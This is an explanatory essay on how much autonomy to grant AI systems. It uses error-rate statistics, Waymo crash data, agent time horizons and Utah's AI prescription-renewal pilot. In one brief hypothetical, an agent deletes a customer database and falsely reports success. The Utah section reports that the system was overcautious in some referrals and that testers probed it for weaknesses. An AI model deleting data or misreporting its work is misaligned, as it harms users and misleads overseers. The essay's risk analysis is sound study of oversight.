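# Deciding How Much Autonomy to Grant AI Systems: Error Rates, Acceptable Risk and the Price of a Life

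## Autonomy, error and risk: what has to be decided

An AI system acts autonomously to the extent that it can make and carry out a decision before a person checks it. Hospitals, carmakers, public agencies and software companies now have to decide how much autonomy to allow, and for which decisions. Both the systems and the people whose work they take over make mistakes, so an organisation must decide which mistakes it will accept, how often, and in return for what benefits. Decision theory, health economics, safety regulation and moral philosophy all provide methods for making this choice.

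Take a hospital with a steady stream of chest X-rays, many of which show nothing wrong. It can have a radiologist read every one. Or it can let software issue the report whenever the software classes the X-ray as normal, and send only the remainder to the radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, set out the second arrangement for the United Kingdom, where radiologists are scarce and many X-rays wait more than a month for a report. In their version the clinician could still ask for a radiologist to look. (UK law does not yet permit the arrangement, because a human operator has to sign off each report.)

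The radiologist's reading is a *review*, a person's check of a single decision before it takes effect. Dropping it frees time for difficult X-rays but removes the chance that the radiologist notices what the software missed. How much that matters depends partly on the software's *error rate*, the share of X-rays it gets wrong (for a car, errors might be counted per mile). Radiologists get X-rays wrong too, so the software's error rate has to be compared with that of a *comparator*, whatever would make the decision if the software did not. In this hospital that is a radiologist with a long worklist, who may do worse than a rested specialist taking part in a study.

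### Levels of autonomy

There are intermediate arrangements between having a radiologist read every image and letting software report alone. The table gives four *autonomy levels*, which differ in how much a system may do before a person must approve its actions, can intervene in them, or learns about them. The second example is an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to take actions such as browsing websites, running code or buying things.

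| Autonomy level | An X-ray that looks normal | A business trip that needs rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Software marks the image; a radiologist reads it and writes the report | The agent lists flights; the traveller books one |
| Acts after approval | Software drafts the report; it goes out once a radiologist signs | The agent fills in the booking; it pays once the traveller agrees |
| Acts unless stopped | The draft goes out at a set hour unless a radiologist holds it | The agent announces its choice and pays an hour later unless the traveller objects |
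| Acts alone | The report goes out; a radiologist looks only on request | The agent pays; the traveller finds the ticket in the inbox |

Scales of this kind began with research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people on the surface control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, and divided control between person and computer into ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, generalised the scale. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person afterwards.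 The 2000 paper also splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level. A hospital could therefore let software analyse the image entirely by itself but have a person issue the report.

In the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, described the two middle rows of the table, as applied to unmanned vehicles, as management by consent and management by exemption. If the person in charge is asleep or overloaded, the system does nothing under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exemption. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has a comparable four-level scale. At one level, people can correct or override an automatic decision after the system has made it, which protects them only against mistakes that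 someone can still undo.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates the levels with a request for a study of generative AI's economic impact. When the user is an operator, the agent proposes search terms while the user plans and does the research. When the user is a collaborator, the two divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any point. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and works for long stretches, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same scale to sort companies' own agents by risk. It describes the approver as someone the agent contacts only in specified risky situations, and the observer as someone who can only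 monitor.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale, by Feng and colleagues, with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues that uses "consultant" differently. Morris and colleagues apply the word to an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues apply it to a human working with an agent that leads.

Feng and colleagues mainly claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developers make it ask before every step, while a weak one can do simple sums unsupervised all day. This is plainly right as engineering, since anyone can add an approval button, but the button may not restrain the agent in practice. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) count it as delegation when someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with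 little checking, and they warn that approval can become a rubber stamp under time pressure. They concede that nobody yet knows how common this is. Still, a hospital whose radiologists sign several hundred drafts a day may be giving its AI more autonomy than its written procedure shows.

### One task, one setting, one period

Permission for an AI system to act alone is much narrower than a general judgement that the system is "ready". In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a European CE mark, the certification a medical device needs for sale in the EU, for software that reports some breast-screening images with no radiologist reading them. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the permission covers examinations that the software classifies as clearly normal, and every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist.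 It applies to organised screening of the general population and excludes women who come in with symptoms. It can also lapse. Vara says its monitoring system tracks scanner changes, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the figures go outside set limits.

The evidence must closely match the level of autonomy being granted. The largest study behind Vara's software tested radiologists reading with AI support, which is a lower level of autonomy than the one now certified. Good results in that study show that the software and radiologists do well together, but they do not establish how many cancers the software would miss without a radiologist.

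Some sites reach full autonomy in stages. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a vendor's listing for software that signs off normal chest X-rays, recommends the product for departments that already run a semi-autonomous version. That order makes sense because a hospital can count disagreements between software and radiologist only while a radiologist is reading the X-rays. Nash and colleagues point out that autonomy removes this routine check, and suggest that radiologists keep reading a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared.

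An agent with access to email, files and a payment card can do so many things that one level for all of them would be either useless or reckless. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose drawing a "delegation envelope" around the actions an agent may take alone. Their travel agent may rebook by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than a set amount. Near the limit it asks, and beyond the limit it passes the case to a person or does nothing. They give the general rule as an inequality. The agent may take action *a* alone only if

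Pr(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a required level of confidence that never falls as severity rises. The conditions are that the agent has understood the task, relied on permitted evidence, used a permitted method and had the authority to act. Reformatting a document might pass at modest confidence, while a medical recommendation would need far more. Permission for each step does not add up to permission for the sequence, either: a company may let someone draft a payment or approve one, and forbid the same person to do both. Armesto and Kolb offer all this as a framework and have not tested it on a working system, but it does show how fine-grained a grant of autonomy can be.

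### Errors and what they cost

A medical test is "positive" when it finds something, so a *false positive* is a healthy X-ray that the software flags as abnormal, and a *false negative* is an abnormal X-ray that it clears as normal. In the hospital's proposed workflow, a false negative is sent out as a finished report, while a false positive goes to a radiologist, who will probably correct it but has to spend time reading it. Nash and colleagues add that many false alarms may also bias the radiologist and lead to needless tests.

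*Severity* is how much harm an error does. A Danish study, summarised in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), graded missed findings by what a radiologist would have done about them. A clinically insignificant finding is reported but needs no action. A clinically significant one needs some action. A critical one would make the radiologist phone the referring doctor at once, check whether the clinician already knew, or state explicitly that the patient needs follow-up imaging.

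*Reversibility* is how far someone can still undo the harm, and it depends on the error and on how long it goes unnoticed. Staff can reposition a misplaced catheter once they notice it. A doctor can treat a missed tumour later, but by then it has grown. An error that is soon revealed by pain or a second test is easier to reverse than one with no obvious signs, so a patient sent home with a reassuring report is worse off than one on a ward where a nurse checks on them.

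*Probability* is how likely each error is for a given X-ray. For a miss it combines two things, how often X-rays are abnormal and how often the software clears an abnormal one. *Expected loss* then multiplies the probability of each harm by its size and adds up the results:

expected loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

where each *p* is the probability of one kind of harm and each *L* its size. A rare critical miss can outweigh a great many false alarms in this sum. The hospital would work it out twice, with review and without, and see whether the loss that review prevents is larger than what review costs; the error rate at which the two are equal is the break-even rate. The formula has an awkward requirement, though. Every *L* must be in the same unit, so somebody has to say how many hours of a radiologist's time weigh as much as a late cancer diagnosis.

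### Risk and uncertainty

The calculation also requires probabilities. Economists, following Frank Knight's 1921 work, speak of *risk* when the probabilities are known and *uncertainty* when they are not. The hospital faces something close to risk if it has run the software alongside its radiologists for two years, with the same scanners and similar patients, and counted the misses. It faces considerable uncertainty if it has just bought the software based on trials elsewhere.

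*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies of software that sorts chest X-rays. The share of abnormal X-rays the software caught (its *sensitivity*) ranged from 66.7% to 99.9%. The review's statistical analysis attributes the differences to whether the patients came from the general population or from hospitals. Yet the highest and lowest figures both come from general-population studies, and the highest is from the lead author's own study. A hospital reading this review would not know which figure to expect.

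A known probability can go out of date. New scanners, a changing mix of patients or revised diagnostic criteria can all degrade a system's performance, which engineers call drift. Someone facing risk, where the probabilities are known, can calculate and choose, but under uncertainty, where they aren't, it may be better to gather information first, with a trial, a random audit or a permission that expires.

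### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

The overall accuracy of such a system can mislead badly. One study in the review by Vasilev and colleagues covered just over a million X-rays from India, of which 3,033 were abnormal. According to the review's table, the software made 1,015 errors, so it was right 99.9% of the time. But in 1,011 of those errors it classed an abnormal X-ray as normal, which means it missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Labelling every X-ray normal would have been right 99.7% of the time.

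Accuracy counts false positives and false negatives equally. Suppose, with invented figures, that two programs each make 20 errors in 1,000 X-rays. One misses 2 sick patients and raises 18 false alarms, while the other misses 18 and raises 2. Their accuracy is identical, but any hospital would prefer one to the other. They might be the same program at different settings, because the operator can usually choose the threshold for flagging an X-ray. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* notes that the work saved depends on this threshold.

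Counting only the misses is better but still not enough, because some misses are more serious than others. The Danish researchers had 1,231 X-rays with significant findings, 158 of which the hospitals' radiologists had reported as unremarkable. They set the software to miss the same number, and a radiologist graded the misses without knowing which were the software's. According to *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. Louis Plesner, the lead author, thinks this is probably because radiologists consider the patient's circumstances when they read an image and the software does not. When the researchers made the software more sensitive, so that it caught at least 98% of the abnormal X-rays, it made fewer critical misses than the radiologists and could still clear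 between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable X-rays. The study used past X-rays and only one radiologist graded the misses, and Plesner wants a trial in live use before hospitals adopt the method widely. Still, the software did worse than the radiologists at one setting and better at another, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

Two systems can also make the same number of errors, with the same severity, but harm different people. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software caught a smaller share of abnormal X-rays among patients from ethnic minorities. An overall miss rate would not show this, particularly where those patients are few.

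Anyone deciding whether a system may act without review therefore has several questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly may the system do alone, in what setting, for how long, and what happens now instead?
2. Which errors does it make, how often, and how sure is anyone of those figures?
3. How bad is each error, can someone undo it, and does review prevent more loss than it costs?
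4. Where lives are at stake, how should they count in that comparison?
5. Are there risks too high to accept, or decisions that should stay with people, whatever the benefit?
6. What do people lose while the system waits for approval?
7. Who bears the errors, and who gets the benefit?
8. Could one fault repeat across many decisions, or do damage that nobody can repair?

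## Measuring the error rate before and after release

### Choosing a comparator

Suppose that software for renewing repeat prescriptions makes 40 mistakes that harm a patient in every 10,000 requests. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what would happen to the requests without the software. The table lists four possible comparisons, with invented figures.

| Who would decide instead | Patients harmed per 10,000 requests | Does the software, at 40, do better? |
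|---|---|---|
| An average doctor at the end of a long day | 60 | Yes |
| A careful specialist who reads the whole record | 20 | No |
| An average doctor who sees the software's advice | 25 | No |
| Nobody, so some patients run out of medicine | 150 | Yes |

Comparing the AI system with the average doctor is the natural way to find out whether patients would do better than they do now. Comparing it with the careful specialist applies a professional standard, like Britain's requirement that self-driving cars be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. That test is harder, and somewhat unrealistic if these patients have no such specialist to go to.

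Once a clinic has bought the software, the alternative to letting it act alone is usually a doctor who sees its advice, so that is the comparison to make. Evidence that the software beats unaided doctors is a good reason to buy it, but doesn't yet justify removing the doctor. Comparing the software with no service at all is fair where none exists. But almost any software would pass that test, and a health authority could make poor software look acceptable by leaving doctors' posts unfilled.

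In practice, the choice of comparator often depends on which data exist. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers, because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. When it tests how well its cars avoid collisions, it uses a stricter comparator, a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already looking at the hazard. It cannot work out a crash rate for that driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. Nor can it work out a rate for taxi drivers, because there are no public figures on their crashes and mileage.

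### What a clean record proves

Serious errors are rare, so a trial may well finish without one. How much does that prove? Let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of cases in the trial. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The next step is to find the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

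When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a trial of *n* cases turns up no errors, statisticians use the *rule of three* to put a 95% upper bound of 3/*n* on the true error rate. If the true rate were higher than that, a trial of that size would have turned up at least one error more than 95% of the time. Software that reads 300 X-rays without a miss could still be missing 1 in 100. Its true error rate may well be much lower, but it would take a larger trial to show that.

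Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the research institute RAND. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the number of miles is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

where *C* is the level of confidence and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death. With *C* at 95% and *R* at 99.9999989%, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone before their developer could claim to match the average driver. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

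The required test distance depends on the confidence level. By the same formula, 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, would take only 64 million miles, while 99% would take over 420 million. These figures assume no deaths during the test. A single death raises the requirement at 95% confidence to about 435 million miles.

The required test mileage also rises if self-driving cars are compared with sober drivers instead of all drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If we exclude those crashes and assume that drunk driving makes up a small share of all miles, sober driving causes very roughly 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that self-driving cars match that rate would take about 465 million miles without a death.

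Estimating a rate takes far more driving than showing, as above, that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. A car twice as safe would need twice the distance, because deaths would occur half as often.

Injuries are much easier to measure than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving car's rate is no higher. Developers therefore have good reason to look at injuries first, but a low injury rate implies a low death rate only if the two rates are linked in the new system as they are among human drivers. They might not be, because a car could be excellent at avoiding ordinary collisions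 and still have a rare fault that causes fatal ones.

The mathematics also assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as the engineer Lorenzo Strigini put it in a discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But developers frequently update their software and move into new cities. Strictly, each change starts the count again. In practice, most of the old evidence probably still applies after a small update, but no formula determines how much less weight it should get.

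Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe before release by test driving alone. They call for other testing methods and for regulation that can adapt as evidence comes in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the cars are on the road.

### Waymo's record

Ten years later, there is a large body of evidence from the road. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. They took the crash data from the reports that US regulators require of every company running such cars. For the human benchmark, they used police crash records and state mileage estimates, and kept only the vehicle types, road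 types and places that matched Waymo's driving.

Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of all three outcomes tested: crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Waymo's cars were not significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash.

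Waymo now publishes the same comparison on its website for a much longer distance. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, Waymo reports:

| Type of crash | Fewer crashes than the benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% |
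| Any reported injury | 841 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 87 | 93% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault, and they count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and usually only one of the two belongs to the company's fleet. The United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashes with the lower figure would make the robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

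Quartz, relaying a report by the Los Angeles Times, lists three complaints about these numbers: the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, there are too few severe crashes to draw firm conclusions, and most of the data come from Waymo or its partners.

The complaint about company data is partly justified. Waymo supplies the mileage, which is the denominator of every rate, and the 2025 paper is Waymo's own, although it passed peer review. But the crash reports go to the regulator, and hiding an injury crash would break a federal reporting order. Waymo also lets anyone download the list of crashes and redo the calculation. It would still be better if more people outside the company did the analysis.

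Defensible choices about how to calculate the human benchmark can change it considerably. Police never hear about many minor injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, and assuming reported crashes are 68% of the total, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. It weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

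Local driving makes an even bigger difference. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is similar in both, at 0.67 and 0.56. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mainly because human crash rates differ. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and the benchmark excludes freeways, so the results are little evidence of how Waymo would perform in a Minneapolis winter or on a long freeway trip.

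For severe crashes, a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, implies that the benchmark predicts about 58 and Waymo had about 3. A count that small varies by chance. The exact Poisson method, a standard way to put a range around a small count, gives an underlying number between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also be too low, because Waymo includes a crash only when a police report confirms the injury, and leaves its status as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. Neither adjustment comes close to eliminating the difference, and the much larger count of injury crashes is also below the benchmark.

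The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers in the same cities is strong, but it does not yet establish a lower death rate on its own. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in any crash with a Waymo car, by the rule of three a rate as high as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles would still be plausible, which is no better than the average American driver's. The national rate is also a crude comparison for city taxis, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and freeways. The injury evidence was never meant to compare the cars with a sober, attentive driver.

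Waymo prepares a *safety case* to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo does not use these figures for that decision, but crash data from the road later provide a check on whether the argument was right.

### AI agents and the 50% success rate

Miles are a convenient unit for driving because one mile is roughly as hard as the next. An AI agent may get both two-minute and two-day tasks, and it is much more likely to fail at the long ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, therefore measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The *50% time horizon* is the task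 length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, and the figure does not mean that anyone can leave the agent unsupervised for four hours.

METR's curve is logistic, and a simplified version is

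chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with a horizon of four hours and *b* equal to 1. Its 80% horizon is one hour. For 95% success the tasks would have to take a person no more than about 13 minutes, for 99% about two and a half minutes, and for 99.9% about 14 seconds. The real numbers depend on *b*, and nobody should trust the curve far from the tasks used to fit it. To support the claim of 99.9% directly, one would need 3,000 attempts without a failure.

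An agent with a 50% success rate can still be very useful when its work is quick to check. A programmer who can tell in five minutes whether four hours' worth of code works will gladly hand over the task and discard half the attempts. The horizon is therefore informative about agents that act after approval, but much less so about agents that act alone, because their failed attempts also take effect.

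Like overall accuracy, the success rate doesn't measure how severe a failure is. An agent that stops and reports that it is stuck scores the same as one that deletes the customer database and reports success.

Two agents with the same success rate can also differ in how predictable their failures are. Suppose each succeeds 90% of the time, but one always fails at the same tenth of the tasks, say those that involve dates in two time zones, while the other fails at random. The company can withhold those tasks from the first agent and let it do everything else, but there is no similar set of tasks to withhold from the second. Running every task several times would reveal this difference, which a single average over many tasks conceals.

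Small error rates also add up over a sequence of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps correctly 82% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time. This assumes that its errors are independent and that it never notices them. Agents that check their work do better, but a pilot that tests single steps can't measure how much better.

### Releasing a system in stages

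If evidence about rare errors only comes with use, an organisation can let use grow with the evidence. The usual order has four stages.

1. *Shadow running.* The software makes its decisions, but nobody acts on them. Staff work as before, and someone compares the results. Where they disagree, a third person should decide who was right, since staff make mistakes too.
2. *Full review.* The software's decision takes effect once a person has approved it. This shows how it copes with live cases, and the organisation can slip in a few known errors to find out whether the reviewers are really reading.
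3. *Sampled review.* The software acts first, and a person checks a random share of its decisions afterwards. The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only the errors that somebody notices.
4. *Acting alone in a narrow setting.* The software handles a defined group of easy cases by itself, and a small random check continues for as long as it is in use.

Test drives with a trained operator behind the wheel fall between shadow running and full review. The operator takes over when something seems about to go wrong, and as Kalra and Paddock describe, the developer later works out what the car would have done without the intervention. This protects the public, but it means the developer has to guess whether some crashes would have happened.

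The organisation should write down its rule for moving from one stage to the next before it sees any results. By the time results come in, it has paid for the software and perhaps announced it, and a disappointing error rate will look like a temporary early problem. Suppose a clinic decides that it can tolerate one harmful error in 1,000 decisions. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 reviewed cases without a harmful error before moving on. If one does occur, it needs about 4,750 cases in total, with no second error. The clinic should also fix the number of cases in advance. If it recalculates every week and stops on the first good week, a poor system has many chances to pass by luck.

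The rule for withdrawing autonomy should be easier to trigger, because more people may be harmed while we wait for proof of danger. Suppose a hospital reviews 200 of the software's decisions each month and accepts an error rate of 0.5%, so it expects one error a month. It returns to full review if a month's sample contains four or more errors. If the software's error rate is still 0.5%, this happens by chance in about 2% of months, or about once every four years. If the error rate rises to 2%, the sample will contain four or more errors in 57% of months, and the hospital has an 81% chance of noticing within two months. Lowering the limit to three would catch the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

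Monthly counts are too slow for the worst errors, so a single critical error should stop the software until someone has explained it. A new model version, patient type or data supplier should also send the system back at least one stage. The system can only be withdrawn if somebody can take over its work. A hospital that has let half its radiologists go cannot return to having radiologists read every X-ray, even if its procedure requires it.

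### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in such decisions. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

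The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to 12 more. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a physician.

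Review falls away in three phases. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every one afterwards. From then on they check 5% to 10% each month. (Press accounts differ: Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, gives 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine.)

By the rule of three, if physicians find no harmful error among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they find none among all 1,250, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. Those bounds are for all the drugs together. The list has about 190, from vitamin C to blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug. If five of them took a blood thinner and all five renewals were correct,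 the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%.

Doctronic's application relies on a test of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the physician's 99.2% of the time, and Doctronic reports that the system invented no clinical facts. Even with no inventions in 500 consultations, the true rate of invention could be as high as 0.6%, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. One of the founders told Politico that the system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which no trial could demonstrate.

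The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the system approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and, later, how satisfied patients are and how long a renewal takes. It sets no required level for any of these measures. Either side can end the pilot at any time for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify in advance what results should lead the state to withdraw permission.

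That gap became important in April, when the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. In a letter, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that physicians were still approving every renewal, that the system had to show "consistent safety" before the next phase, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The first point is a good reply to a demand for immediate suspension, but the other two are weaker without a number that defines consistent safety.

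The two sides also compared the system with different kinds of renewal. The board described a renewal as a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and interactions. Doctronic's application describes clinicians who often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and rural counties where there may be no clinician at all. Both descriptions are probably true of some renewals. When the state considered whether to require access to patients' health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also used average practice as the standard. It weighed the benefits of access against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription.

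The state's first update came after about three months. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded the cases in which physicians disagreed with the system and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

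TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the system proposed to renew 720 and passed 280 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 655 of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They thought 193 of the referrals were right and 87 were overcautious. The state's AI office welcomed the overcaution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

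The 65 are the main concern because in the later phases they would have gone straight to the pharmacy. A physician who wants a blood test has not found a harmful error, and most of those patients might have been fine. The 91% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a second physician would have agreed with the first. It may also overstate the system's accuracy, because the reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might have had no way to notice.

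Checking only a sample of cases delays the discovery of rare errors. Suppose the system eventually handles 1,000 renewals a month, with one harmful error among them. A 10% sample would include that error about one month in ten, and a 5% sample about one month in twenty. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget also describes, worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it first received. A small sample would be poor at detecting the effects of such changes.

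HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah later dropped two drugs from the list but kept the pilot going. In October the state approved three more pilots and this time brought in outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). One of the new companies, Nolla Health, prescribes acne treatments without a doctor writing the prescription. Physicians review the prescriptions for its first 100 patients before they go out, those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, and at least 10% a month from then on. A clean record over the first 100 would rule out only error rates above 3%, a weaker result than Doctronic has to show. But Nolla's errors do less harm, because its list has only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects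 are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla also met the licensing board before it started, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

Another newcomer, August AI, renews existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a system that similarly moves from review before the refill to review afterwards, and that also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. HealthDay reports that regulators must agree in writing before any reduction in human oversight, so reaching a certain number of patients is not enough for August AI to move on.

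## Calculating when a system should act alone

### The break-even error rate

Review is worth paying for when it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *L* the loss from one error, *c* the cost of one review and *r* the share of errors that review catches. If the system acts alone, the expected loss per decision is *eL*. With review, the organisation pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected loss is *c* + *e*(1 − *r*)*L*. Review therefore pays when

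*c* + *e*(1 − *r*)*L* < *eL*.

Subtracting *e*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves

*c* < *erL*,

and dividing by *rL* gives the error rate at which the two sides are equal:

break-even error rate = *c* / (*rL*).

Below this rate the system should act alone, and above it a person should check.

The hospital from the earlier example needs this answer only for the X-rays that its software classes as normal, since a radiologist reads the others anyway. Suppose a reading costs $10 and a missed abnormality costs $100,000 on average. Both figures are invented. If a miss can kill, *L* must also include a value for the risk of death. If radiologists would catch every abnormality the software misses, the break-even rate is 10 misses per 100,000 cleared X-rays. If they would catch half, it is 20.

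The three largest studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed all had higher miss rates than that. The last column of the table is the number of misses divided by the number of X-rays the software cleared.

| Country | X-rays that were abnormal | Abnormal X-rays the software caught | Misses per 100,000 cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 45% | 99.9% | 92 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 96.2% | 80 |
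| India | 0.3% | 66.7% | 100 |

The formula should use the miss rate per cleared X-ray. That rate is almost the same for the software in Russia and in India, even though the software in Russia caught a far larger share of abnormal X-rays, because the Indian sample contained so few abnormal X-rays.

At $100,000 per miss, review that catches even half the misses saves far more than it costs in all three countries. But this result depends heavily on *L*. With 80 misses per 100,000, a $10 reading that catches every miss breaks even when the average miss costs $12,500. The average could be that low if most misses are old scars that need no treatment.

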